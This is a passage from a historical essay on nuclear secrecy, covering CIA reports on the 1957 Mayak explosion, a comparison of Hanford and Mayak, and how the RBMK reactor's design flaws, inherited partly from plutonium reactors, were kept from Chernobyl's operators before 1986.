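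Soran and Stillman were right about the river, but acid rain was a poor explanation for the testimony they quoted from Lev Tumerman, the scientist who had driven through the area in 1960. He passed a road sign that said not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and on both sides he saw no people or livestock, only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Acid rain does not lead a government to demolish villages and ban fishing. Soran and Stillman knew that Soviet waste handling might be worse than American practice, yet they rejected the explanation that most directly threatened confidence in American waste storage.

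### What the CIA knew

The earliest of the CIA reports in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's papers dates from eight months after the explosion.

| Date of report | What informants had told the CIA |
|---|---|
| May 1958 | Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair said that an accidental "atomic explosion" had happened in Chelyabinsk province that spring, and most thought several score people had died |
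| March 1959 | An accident at a plant near Kasli in the winter of 1957 had led to the food closures in Kamensk-Uralsky |
| August 1959 | Contaminated soil had forced the authorities to resettle several communities |
| February 1961 | The Techa was radioactive, villages had burned, and an explosion had wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant in March 1958 |
| December 1961 | A huge explosion in April 1960 or May 1961 had covered the trees in red dust |

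By 1961, the CIA had good reason to believe that a serious accident had contaminated the area and driven people from their homes, but it had no reliable date or cause. In a secret assessment of October 1981, which appears in BACM Research's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident Documents*, CIA analysts were still listing five possible events, including a reactor failure and a large explosion of stored chemicals. They thought a release of waste had probably caused the most contamination, but that several incidents together had created the problem. This assessment casts doubt on Rabl's (2012) claim, in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, that informants and spy photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960.

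The secrecy also left other parts of the American government uninformed. In 1978 Peter Bradford, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asked his staff what they could find out about the accident. A delegation visiting the Soviet Union had shown its hosts a newspaper article about it, and the hosts replied that they knew nothing and dealt only with peaceful power stations. His staff eventually gave Bradford unclassified CIA reports that an anti-nuclear campaign group had already obtained.

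### Did Washington protect its own nuclear industry?

The Critical Mass Energy Project requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and in November 1977 the CIA gave it 14, three of which were news items, and withheld 15 others. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported the group's charge that the agency had kept the accident secret for nearly twenty years. Rabl writes that the documents stayed secret to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford.

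Nothing in the released reports from 1958 to 1961 supports this. They are raw accounts from informants and do not mention American reactors. The CIA would have classified such accounts whatever they were about, so nobody had to decide to hide this accident in particular. In a 1977 letter, the agency cited its director's legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, and details of its staff, for all 15 documents it withheld, and it gave no other reason for four of them.

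That reason was plausible here, although an agency can always give it. The office worker's report named the farm where he had helped with the harvest and a woman he had met at a party. Soviet police could probably have identified him from those details.

Protecting informants is a weaker excuse for total silence. The visitors to Brussels had said that the accident was widely known throughout the Soviet Union, so a short public statement would hardly have exposed any of them. It would also have embarrassed an enemy, and the best circumstantial argument for Rabl's view is that the United States passed up such easy propaganda. The United States may also have stayed silent because its information was poor. A statement that an atomic explosion had occurred in the spring of 1958 would have been wrong about both the date and the cause.

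The only direct evidence of a domestic motive dates from twenty years later. In October 1978 the CIA's panel of nuclear advisers suggested publishing an unclassified account. The agency's acting head of scientific intelligence advised against it in a memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (CIA, 1978). He warned that the CIA might "get caught in the middle" of the intense American debate over nuclear power and waste storage, and wrote that the agency was under no real pressure to release anything.

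This memo shows that domestic politics influenced the CIA's silence in 1978, but it doesn't show that the agency was protecting the industry. Its writer believed that a waste explosion was "a scientifically incredible event" and that the public stories were greatly exaggerated. An official account saying so would have reassured people about nuclear waste, which the industry would have welcomed. He seems to have wanted mainly to keep his agency out of an argument. The 1981 assessment also reached a reassuring conclusion, that Kyshtym had "little relevance" to the safety of current technology, and the CIA kept that secret too.

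The Energy Department had more at stake because it stored the same kind of waste. Its doubts about Medvedev may have been sincere, but they also served its interests. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman, 1990) reported that officials and contractors at Hanford had known since the 1970s that waste tanks there could explode but had not told their superiors. One tank regularly gave off bursts of hydrogen. The department's investigator blamed complacency and poor management. A manager for the contractor, Westinghouse, denied any plot and said that safety reports had described the hydrogen for years. The department's waste director, who had visited Kyshtym, thought Hanford's waste was too cool to explode in the same way. Even so, Myers had assured Congress in 1978 that no such accident was credible, while people at one of his plants knew otherwise.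 If American engineers had taken Medvedev seriously in 1976, they would have had a reason to check the tanks sooner.

### Moscow's admission

The Soviet government confirmed the explosion in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, Boris Nikipelov, a deputy head of Sredmash, described a contaminated strip 105 kilometres long and 8 to 9 kilometres wide, from which officials had "urgently evacuated" more than 10,000 people. Some of them had in fact waited months. The official news agency, Tass, said there had been no casualties and that the accident had stayed secret because it happened at a military plant.

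That explanation fits the information claim, but military secrecy alone cannot explain the timing of the Soviet admission, since Mayak was as much a military site in 1989 as it had been ten years earlier. Soviet politics had changed, as Mikhail Gorbachev's government loosened censorship. According to the Deseret News, the admission came in a Tass report on a public debate in Chelyabinsk about building a new nuclear power station. The other releases at Mayak were confirmed from the early 1990s onward. In *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) connect the growth of international research there with the end of the Cold War, which had hindered scientific cooperation.

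### Two plutonium cities

In *Plutopia* (2013), Brown makes the best-known case that Hanford and Mayak were alike. She argues that both governments built comfortable, heavily subsidised towns for the plants' permanent workers, who accepted secrecy and surveillance in exchange for security and prosperity. Poorer people, including temporary workers and farmers outside the towns, bore much of the risk. Her argument helps explain why so few insiders complained, without relying on fear of prison.

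But similar towns did not mean similar exposures, or similar rights.

| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Main releases | Nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, 1944–47 | About 2.7 million curies into the Techa, 1949–56, and 2 million carried off by the wind in 1957 |
| Exposure or expected harm | About 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 people | 650 to 1,300 milligray in the worst villages before evacuation |
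| Evacuation because of releases | None | More than 10,000 people after the explosion |
| Disclosure delay | About 41 years for the routine releases and 36 for the Green Run | Almost 32 years for the explosion and about 40 for the river |
| What residents could use to force disclosure | Information law, courts, newspapers and Congress | Almost nothing before the late 1980s |

The curie figures in the table are not directly comparable because the two plants released different substances, and a whole-body dose is not equivalent to a thyroid dose. The difference in harm is still large. No released record suggests that anyone living near Hanford received enough radiation to fall ill within days.

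Regime type explains only part of that difference. The Techa was a tiny river, and the Soviet Union was poorer than the United States and racing to catch up. Both programmes also cut their worst routine releases within a few years, before the public knew about them. But a dictatorship could leave thousands of people beside a contaminated river, or move them without explanation, with little fear of what they might do.

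The weapons explanation fits the length of the disclosure delays well. Two opposite political systems kept similar secrets for three or four decades, and the democracy was slightly slower to disclose them. But the delays ended differently. Hanford's neighbours could use the law to get the files, and from 1990 thousands of people sued the companies that had run the plant, while Mayak's neighbours had to wait for the state to change. The first official documents about the Mayak accident had become public in Washington in 1977, because American campaigners had a legal right to request them.

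## What the RBMK inherited from plutonium reactors

The explosion at Mayak and the fire at Windscale happened at plants that made material for bombs. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was at a civil power station, but its design descended from plutonium reactors. It was an RBMK, which uses graphite to keep the chain reaction going and water to carry away the heat. People often say the Soviet Union built the RBMK to make weapons plutonium, and some blame this origin for its faults. If they are right, Chernobyl is strong evidence for the design claim.

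### The line from plutonium to electricity

Hanford's first reactors had a stack of graphite blocks with water flowing past the fuel in separate channels. La Radioactivité's *RBMK reactors*, a French guide, describes how Soviet engineers took this layout much further. Besides the reactors at Mayak, they built eight graphite production reactors in Siberia, five at Seversk and three at Zheleznogorsk, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors*.

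Engineers adapted some production reactors to also supply nearby towns with heat and electricity. The historian Sonja Schmid (2021) notes in *From “Inherently Safe” to “Proliferation Resistant”* that Soviet delegates announced the start-up of one of these, the "Second Ivan", at a 1958 Geneva conference and called it a Siberian nuclear power plant.

World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* names three smaller electricity-generating reactors as the RBMK's forerunners: a 5-megawatt unit at Obninsk, which started in 1954, and two prototypes at Beloyarsk, which started in 1964 and 1968. The RBMK was designed between 1964 and 1966. NIKIET, the institute that proposed it, had gained its experience with "industrial reactors", the Soviet code for plutonium reactors. The first RBMK started near Leningrad in 1973 and could generate 1,000 megawatts, about ten times as much as the first Beloyarsk unit.

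The designers kept the graphite and the separate water-cooled channels, and let workers isolate a single channel and change its fuel while the rest of the reactor kept running. Refuelling at power suits a plutonium producer because plutonium-239 left too long in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-240, which is undesirable in bombs. It also suits an electricity company, because the station rarely has to stop. PNNL's *The RBMK*, a profile by an American government laboratory, lists refuelling at power among the type's strengths. It adds that the core could lose all electrical power for up to an hour without expected damage.

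### How boiling raises the power

Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. A reactor of this kind therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. According to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, the main candidates are carbon, in the form of graphite, and hydrogen or its heavier form, deuterium, in water. Most Western power reactors use ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the chain reaction is to absorb some of them.

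If the power of an RBMK rises a little, more of the water in its channels boils. Steam is much less dense than water, so it absorbs fewer neutrons, while the graphite goes on slowing them as before. More slow neutrons reach the uranium and the power rises again, which boils more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient. In a reactor that relies on water as its moderator, boiling weakens the chain reaction because steam slows neutrons less effectively.

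The effect matters a great deal in an RBMK because so much of its water boils. Boiling starts about a third of the way up each channel, and by the top, steam fills nearly 80 percent of the space, according to Westinghouse Hanford Company's *Chernobyl Lessons Learned Review of N Reactor* (1987). Hotter fuel has the opposite effect and slows the reaction. In normal operation, that slowing was enough to make the reactor as a whole resist a rise in power, but it was not enough on the night of the accident.

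Physicists measure such effects against β (beta), the small fraction of neutrons that emerge seconds after fission. A reactor normally needs these late neutrons to keep its chain reaction going, which gives people and machines time to control it. If reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, rises above β, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and power can multiply faster than any control rod can move. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by an international group of safety experts, reports that losing all the coolant would have raised the reactivity of an RBMK in regular operation by four to five times β.

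### Graphite, fuel and size

An RBMK developed this fault as it operated. At first, fixed absorbers in many of the channels soaked up the surplus neutrons from the fresh fuel. As the fuel burned, operators replaced the absorbers with more fuel. At Leningrad's first unit, the void coefficient rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers in place to +5.1β with 32. Chernobyl's fourth unit had one absorber left at the time of the accident.

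The Leningrad measurements appear in a report by N. A. Shteynberg's commission, which investigated the accident for the Soviet safety regulator in 1990 and 1991. The IAEA later reprinted its findings. The commission traced the high values to a wish to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel, for economy. A power company has that motive, but a weapons programme takes its fuel out early, so an RBMK that used the same fuel to make bomb plutonium would probably have had a less dangerous void coefficient than one that made electricity.

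The core's size made the problem worse. It was 7 metres tall and nearly 12 metres wide, so large that the chain reaction in one part had little influence on distant parts. Operators had to manage the core almost as if it were several reactors. With the void coefficient near +5β, an imbalance between sides of the core could develop in about three minutes. In 1976 the authorities decided to raise the proportion of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 percent and to add automatic local controls, but the coefficient still approached +5β as the fuel burned.

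The designers had also miscalculated how reactivity would change as the water boiled. They expected it to rise by about 2β, then fall below zero once the channels were dry, so that a reactor without coolant would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave a rise of 5β and a runaway reaction. The commission partly blamed outdated Soviet computers and poor software.

Savelii Feinberg, a physicist who helped conceive the RBMK's core, had doubts early on. In 1973 he told a colleague that they would have to go back and "check and refine" all their calculations. He died weeks later, shortly before the first unit started. According to Schmid, Feinberg's successors built more RBMKs without the review he had planned.

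The inherited layout made a positive void coefficient possible, but later choices about fuel and graphite made it as large as it was. After 1986, engineers put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core, raised the uranium-235 content to 2.4 percent, and required operators to keep more control rods inserted. These changes cut the coefficient to about +β while leaving the graphite, the water and the channels in place. Bastien (2000) points out in *RBMK reactors* that using less graphite was another remedy. PNNL reported in 1997 that designers had changed an unfinished RBMK at Kursk so that its coefficient would be negative, though Russia later cancelled the reactor.

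### Control rods that first added power

Most of the control rods had a graphite section about 4.5 metres long hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. Descriptions of the accident often call the rods "graphite-tipped", which suggests a much smaller piece. When an operator withdrew a rod, the graphite section, called a displacer, followed the absorber into the core and kept out water that would otherwise have absorbed neutrons. This made the rod more effective, because moving it exchanged a strong absorber for a very weak one.

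The fault was that each rod's graphite displacer was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Because water absorbs neutrons and graphite moderates them, the shutdown system briefly raised the power in the lower part of the core.

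This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbing sections began to work at once, but the operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn almost all of them. The commission cited later research showing that with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, the emergency shutdown would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds, partly because the rods had to push through water in narrow channels.

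Nothing in the plutonium programme required rods like these. A 1965 draft of the design had absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, enough to cover the full height of the core, and reserved 68 of its 212 rods for emergencies. In the final version, most absorbers were only 5 metres long, and the first RBMKs had 21 emergency rods. The draft, which was closer in time to the plutonium reactors, was safer in this respect.

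The slow shutdown had a civil justification. The designers argued in their documents that where an RBMK supplied a large share of a region's electricity, stopping it abruptly was unacceptable, so most emergencies should lead to a controlled reduction in power. Shteynberg's commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by its usefulness to the electricity grid. After the accident, engineers developed and installed a system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds.

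### The missing containment

Most Western power reactors stand inside a strong, sealed building meant to hold radioactive material if other safeguards fail. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, this building held nearly all of the radioactivity even though much of the fuel melted. An RBMK instead had separate strong compartments around some of its pipes and a weaker space around the core.

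The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels out of more than 1,600. If several more burst together, the pressure would lift the heavy cover above the core. Because the channels were welded to the cover, lifting it would break the rest of them and could pull out the control rods. This happened at Chernobyl. Some engineers had earlier considered the RBMK safer than a reactor with a single pressure vessel because they thought an accident was unlikely to affect all the channels at once.

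Of the RBMK's faults, the lack of full containment best fits the idea that they were inherited from plutonium reactors. American plutonium reactors did not have sealed domes either. But containment was well established abroad by the time the Soviet authorities approved Chernobyl's later units in the 1970s, and they could have departed from their own practice. The worst accident they assumed in their safety case was a break in a pipe up to 30 centimetres wide outside the sealed rooms. They calculated that this would give a child's thyroid a dose of 21 millisieverts. A sealed building around such a large core and its refuelling machine would presumably also have been expensive.

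The commission said nobody had done enough research to know whether a containment building would have markedly reduced the consequences of the explosion.

### Was the RBMK built to make weapons plutonium?

Bastien, a former engineer at the French atomic energy commission, writes that this type of reactor "was originally designed to produce plutonium for military purposes". He lists six military reactors, starting with the first Beloyarsk unit, which the World Nuclear Association treats as a prototype of the RBMK. His statement fairly describes the family, but it doesn't show why the Soviet government ordered the RBMK itself.

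The best evidence that the RBMK had a military purpose is that it could have served one. Operators could have removed its fuel early without stopping the reactor, which appealed to officials during the arms race. The Soviet Union also never exported an RBMK, even to its closest allies, though *Soviet Energy Technologies* records that it sold its other main power reactor, the VVER, to Eastern Europe and Finland. Schmid links the refusal to export RBMKs to their potential for making plutonium.

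The Soviet Union seems to have run its RBMKs to generate electricity rather than to make weapons plutonium. GAO's *Comparison of DOE's Hanford N-Reactor With the Chernobyl Reactor* (1986) reports that Chernobyl's reactors extracted 22.3 megawatt-days of energy per kilogram of uranium, while Hanford's N Reactor, which made weapons plutonium, extracted 1. Fuel that stays in a reactor long enough to yield 22 times as much energy contains plutonium that is much less suitable for bombs.

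The Soviet Union also had special reactors for making plutonium. The last three, in Siberia, closed between 2008 and 2010. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010), they had since 1994 made 18 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that the weapons programme did not use.

Schmid found no evidence in the open record that any RBMK had added to the military plutonium supply, and she considers the promise that it could do so mostly rhetorical. Soviet managers had learned from the dual-purpose reactors that combining plutonium production with power generation caused trouble, mainly because military and civil sites had conflicting secrecy rules. Military secrecy therefore gave them a reason to keep weapons work out of civil power stations.

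*The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) notes, however, that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has declared how much plutonium it made for weapons. Outside estimates depend on assumptions about how hard the production reactors ran, so they could miss a small contribution from an RBMK. Even so, a small contribution would not mean that plutonium was the purpose of more than a dozen large power reactors.

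### Factories, institutes and the state plan

Schmid gives a different explanation for the RBMK in her history of the Soviet nuclear industry, *Producing Power*, and in her later article. In 1965 the civil nuclear programme was in trouble. The government had chosen the VVER, which needed a huge steel pressure vessel that only one factory could make to the required quality. The vessel also had to fit on a railway wagon or barge and pass through tunnels on its way to the site.

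Supporters of nuclear power had argued for almost two decades with people who saw little need for it in a country rich in other fuels. They had won a place for it in the state's economic plans, but missing their targets could have ended the programme. NIKIET's RBMK offered a way to meet the targets. Workers could assemble most of the reactor on site from parts made by factories that did not supply the VVER, so the country could build both types at once. Independent reviewers thought the design needed significant changes, but the government approved it, and the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre, joined NIKIET in revising it.

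The choice of reactor for Chernobyl supports this account. In 1967 planners compared an RBMK, a VVER and a gas-cooled graphite reactor. They rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds but better on equipment availability. Two ministries approved the gas-cooled reactor in September 1968, then switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because its equipment was easier to get.

Part of Schmid's aim is to rebut the popular belief, spread by a television series about Chernobyl, that the Soviet Union accepted the RBMK's faults because the reactor was cheap. The planners' own ranking supports her view. But cost still influenced important details, such as how long the fuel stayed in the core, so her argument explains the choice of the RBMK better than each of its faults.

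Her account still gives the weapons programme a role. The RBMK was ready in the 1960s largely because NIKIET had spent years building plutonium reactors, and it could draw on established suppliers. The shortage of pressure vessels and the pressure to meet the plan gave officials a reason to choose it. A country without that history would probably have had to wait for more vessels or choose another design.

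### Other reactors with military ancestors

If weapons ancestry made the RBMK unsafe, other reactors with similar ancestry should have had similar faults. Many reactor types have military roots. Western pressurised-water reactors developed alongside submarine reactors, and Schmid says that experience with military reactors helped lead to the VVER as well as the RBMK. Britain's Magnox power stations followed Calder Hall, whose reactors made plutonium for bombs as well as electricity. France also spent years on a commercial reactor that produced weapon-grade plutonium before abandoning the design.

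| Reactor | Military connection | Moderator | Direct effect of losing coolant on the chain reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western pressurised-water reactor | Submarine reactors | Water | Weakens it |
| VVER | Soviet military reactors | Water | Weakens it |
| Magnox | Plutonium reactors | Graphite | Very little, because the carbon dioxide coolant absorbs few neutrons |
| N Reactor | Made weapons plutonium itself | Graphite and water | Weakens it |
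| RBMK, before the 1986 changes | Plutonium reactors | Graphite | Strengthens it |

N Reactor is the most useful comparison because it was the only American reactor combining graphite with water cooling that was still operating when Chernobyl exploded. It started in 1963, and from 1966 a utility used its steam to generate electricity. In 1986 it was still making plutonium for weapons, so its military connection was much closer than the RBMK's.

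Yet boiling would have reduced N Reactor's power. Its operators told GAO that ensuring this had been an important part of the design work. The effect came mainly from the proportions of the core. N Reactor had about 5.4 tonnes of graphite for each tonne of uranium, and the RBMK about 9. The RBMK's graphite could slow the neutrons almost perfectly on its own, so its water mostly hindered the chain reaction by absorbing them. N Reactor needed its water for some of the slowing, so losing the water weakened the reaction overall.

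N Reactor's control rods also differed from the RBMK's. They carried their own cooling water and moved through gas-filled channels, so they needed no graphite displacers. Three-quarters of each rod could enter the core in 1.5 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds in an RBMK. If the rods failed, balls containing boron would drop into the core and stop the reaction. Unlike the RBMK, N Reactor had to shut down for refuelling, so even a plutonium producer could manage without refuelling at power.

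Much of this information came from the Energy Department and its contractors, who wanted to reassure the public after Chernobyl. The claim about boiling is fairly secure, because GAO says measurements on the reactor confirmed it. But N Reactor's metal fuel could produce more hydrogen, which is explosive, than the RBMK's oxide fuel if it came into contact with water in an accident. The reactor also had no sealed dome, only a building that would vent steam and filter later releases. Engineers there told the Los Angeles Times (*Troubles Plague U.S. Nuclear Plant Akin to Chernobyl*) that managers had once put production above safety and that the reactor had received very little money in the early 1970s.

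The Soviet state built the VVER in the same years as the RBMK, but the VVER's water-moderated core did not gain power when the water boiled. Both types shared military ancestry, dictatorship and state ownership, so none of these can explain why only the RBMK had a large positive void coefficient. This comparison partly addresses the objection that N Reactor, which was American, could have differed from the RBMK because of better engineering or a more open government.

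The RBMK's weapons origins more plausibly explain why nobody corrected its faults in time. The September 1966 decree that launched the RBMK programme put Sredmash, the weapons ministry, in charge of the reactor's scientific direction, design and fuel. Until 1984, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was also a division of Sredmash. In May 1975, this committee approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units. Shteynberg's commission later found that the design broke at least nine articles of the nuclear safety rules then in force, and that the report listed none of the violations.

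## How the RBMK's known faults were kept from its operators

Shteynberg's commission concluded in the IAEA report that Chernobyl's operating instructions could not have matched the reactor the staff were running, because the safety report left out the violations. The designers had two later chances to correct this. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad station showed how an RBMK could run out of control. In 1983 tests at new reactors, including one at Ignalina in Lithuania, showed that the control rods could briefly raise the power during an emergency shutdown. The people in Chernobyl's control room on 26 April 1986 did not understand either danger.

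### One reactor and two ministries

Sredmash's institute NIKIET designed the RBMK under the Kurchatov Institute's scientific direction, but the Ministry of Power, a civil ministry, ran Chernobyl. The 1966 decree had also given the Ministry of Power the first RBMK station, near Leningrad, but Sredmash ended up running it. Sredmash therefore had the longest experience of operating the reactor it had designed, and Chernobyl's managers depended on it to share what it learned.

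Sredmash had little reason to do so. The Soviet Union had no law on nuclear power, and Shteynberg's commission found that each organisation answered only for its own part of the work. A station needed the approval of the designers and scientists for any important decision, but they bore no responsibility for the result. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met on 3 July 1986 to discuss the causes of the accident, Gorbachev asked who was responsible for 104 failures at Chernobyl in five years. Alexander Meshkov, Sredmash's first deputy minister, replied, "This is not our station," according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*. The Politburo also heard that the government had asked in 1980 for RBMK training centres and that neither ministry had one.

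### The accident at Leningrad

On 30 November 1975, Leningrad's first reactor was running at low power, with its turbine shut down and too many control rods withdrawn, when its heat output surged by 100 megawatts. One fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped from the station. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) calls the event a "mini-Chornobyl" and says the reactor was out of service for several months.

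Officials attributed the Leningrad accident to a badly made fuel channel. Shteynberg's commission found this unconvincing because of how the ministry, Sredmash, responded. In May 1976 it set up a group of experts to reconsider the RBMK's safety. The Kurchatov Institute told the group that the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system to counter the effect of boiling. The group asked NIKIET and the institute to check the calculations, but nobody installed such a system until after 1986. This evidence is indirect, since a faster shutdown would also help when a badly made channel bursts. But the Leningrad operators had also had far too few rods in the core, and the designers changed the rules on the number of rods.

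The new rules set limits on the operating margin, which engineers expressed as the equivalent number of control rods still in the core. If the margin fell below 26 rods, the station's chief engineer had to approve further operation. Below 15, the operators had to shut the reactor down. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who directed the fatal test at Chernobyl, recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other stations thought the limits were meant to keep the power evenly spread through a very large core. Nobody told them that the emergency shutdown might not work properly if the margin was too small.

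Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and spent years defending the operators, so he had an interest in saying this. So did Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's former director. He told the Politburo that he had not known why the 15-rod limit existed, or that "something similar" to his own station's 1982 accident had happened at Leningrad. However, Shteynberg's commission and the international experts confirmed that Chernobyl's staff did not know the causes of the Leningrad accident.

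By 1980 a study of the Chernobyl reactors by their designers at NIKIET had also found that reducing the margin made almost all of the reactor's responses to changes in conditions more dangerous, and that the chain reaction could become very uneven at low power. The designers used the study to analyse the safety of Chernobyl's next reactors but did not revise the instructions for the ones already running.

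### The notice of February 1984

In November and December 1983, engineers preparing two new reactors for operation found that the control rods' graphite sections could add power as the rods entered the core. They measured the effect at Ignalina, which accounts usually credit with the discovery, and at Chernobyl's fourth unit, the reactor that later exploded.

The Kurchatov Institute quickly recognised the danger. In a letter of 23 December, it warned that an emergency shutdown after a fairly ordinary event, such as the loss of one turbine, might increase the chain reaction. It thought a more thorough analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". Proposals followed to redesign the rods, to study how the reactor would behave in an accident and, in the meantime, to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

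On 2 February 1984 NIKIET told other organisations and every station with an RBMK that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and require operators to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. This would have been a weak safeguard. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, well below the existing minimum. Even so, nobody added it to the operating rules or redesigned the rods. In 1977 NIKIET had also proposed pushing a set of shorter rods up into the bottom of the core during an emergency shutdown, but most stations, including Chernobyl at its fourth unit, had not adopted the idea.

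It is unclear how much the stations learned from the letter. The international experts wrote that the chief designer had told the stations about the effect and promised to correct it. The commission said nobody had explained the danger to the operating staff. Both accounts could be right if the letter reached managers who neither understood its importance nor passed it on. According to the experts, people in the industry seem to have believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

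The operating side also had clues. V. P. Volkov, a Kurchatov Institute specialist whose criticisms the commission quoted, wrote that alarms for high or fast-rising power had repeatedly gone off after emergency shutdowns at RBMK stations, when power should have been falling. He blamed the Ministry of Power for not insisting on thorough investigations, but he blamed the reactor's scientific managers more.

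### The missing knowledge on 26 April

The crew at Chernobyl's fourth unit were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. By then the margin had fallen to between six and eight rods, about half the permitted minimum. The crew probably didn't know this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result, and had become unreliable.

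The operators had still broken a rule. Staff had also run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for several hours the day before, and the commission assumed that this was deliberate. Another written limit might not have stopped them. A full explanation could have had more effect, because operators may be more willing to break a rule if they think it concerns the smooth running of the reactor than if they know the emergency stop depends on it. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that the staff had been "confident that it was very reliable". When the operators pressed the emergency button, the rods probably added the power that destroyed the reactor, though the international experts could not be certain.

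The missing information mattered even to crews that followed all the rules, because they could have ended up in much the same position. The commission described how an automatic power reduction, starting at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods, could leave the reactor about an hour later with a margin of fewer than 15 rods and 200 to 300 megawatts of heat. Shutting it down at that point could have caused a similar accident.

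Chernobyl's managers also did not send the test plan to the reactor's designers at NIKIET, the Kurchatov Institute or the safety regulator. The rules did not require them to, but someone at one of these organizations who remembered the letters about the rods might have objected.

### What the Politburo heard in July

Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo on 3 July that the operators' mistakes were the main cause of the accident. But he also said that "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous", and described the faulty control rods and the reactor's strong response to steam. His experts had warned that an international inspection would leave the reactor "ostracized". Valery Legasov, a leading scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, told the meeting that people had known about the RBMK's weak spot for 15 years.

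Sredmash's leaders defended the reactor. Meshkov insisted that it was safe if the staff followed the rules. His minister, Efim Slavsky, called the turbine test completely senseless and asked who had needed it. But in 1976 NIKIET, an institute in his own ministry, had proposed using a slowing turbine in this way. Chernobyl's fourth unit had then gone into service without a proper test of the arrangement.

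Gorbachev told Meshkov that Sredmash, the weapons ministry, had escaped scientific, state and party control. His remark is high-level support for the idea that the ministry's privileged position endangered a civil reactor, but it was also convenient for him as head of the party. In *Top Secret Chernobyl*, Savranskaya (2020) observes that Gorbachev attacked the industry for building stations near cities as though the party leadership had not approved the sites.

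Later that month the official news agency, Tass, blamed the accident on "gross breaches" and named four officials the Politburo had dismissed, according to Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*. They included Meshkov and NIKIET's deputy director, V. S. Yemelyanov. An attentive reader might have wondered why the leadership was punishing the reactor's designers if its operators had caused the explosion.

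### INSAG-1 and INSAG-7

From 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet specialists explained the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna, where Legasov set out the official position. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the agency's head, then wrote a report known as INSAG-1. The agency sent it to member states in September as *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). The group had to rely mostly on what the Soviet delegation told it.

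The delegation disclosed some design faults. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described the reactor's tendency to gain power when its water boiled. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov and INSAG-1 held that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned such weaknesses into a disaster. Six years later INSAG published INSAG-7, which revised much of the case against the operators.

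| What happened | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| The crew disconnected the emergency cooling system | This was a violation | The chief engineer could authorise it, and it did not affect the accident |
| The crew blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
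| Too few control rods remained in the core | This was a violation | This was a violation, and much more dangerous than the first report had indicated |
| The rods added power as they entered the core | The Soviet account had left this out | This was probably a decisive factor |

Foreign analysts worked out the role of the rods for themselves. Some found that boiling alone did not produce a power surge like the one the Soviet delegation had described, so they looked for another mechanism. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in the autumn of 1987, almost four years after the fault was discovered and about 17 months after the accident.

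The delegation knew about the fault in the rods when it kept silent about it in 1986. Less than eight weeks earlier, Shcherbina had described the fault at a meeting that Legasov attended. INSAG-7 says that the group's first report would certainly have been different if the delegation had revealed the fault. The Kurchatov Institute concluded in an internal report that year that only an explanation involving the rods' graphite sections fitted the available data.

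INSAG-7 still faulted the operators, calling their decision to change the test on the spot, with the reactor in an unplanned condition, one of the most reprehensible acts of the night. Dyatlov replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the experts were blaming the staff for conditions that the regulations allowed and that nobody running an RBMK could avoid. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Chernobyl Through the Mist of Decades* (2016) largely supports his view of the design, noting that engineers began modifying the other RBMKs while he was still in prison.

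### Secrecy before and after the explosion

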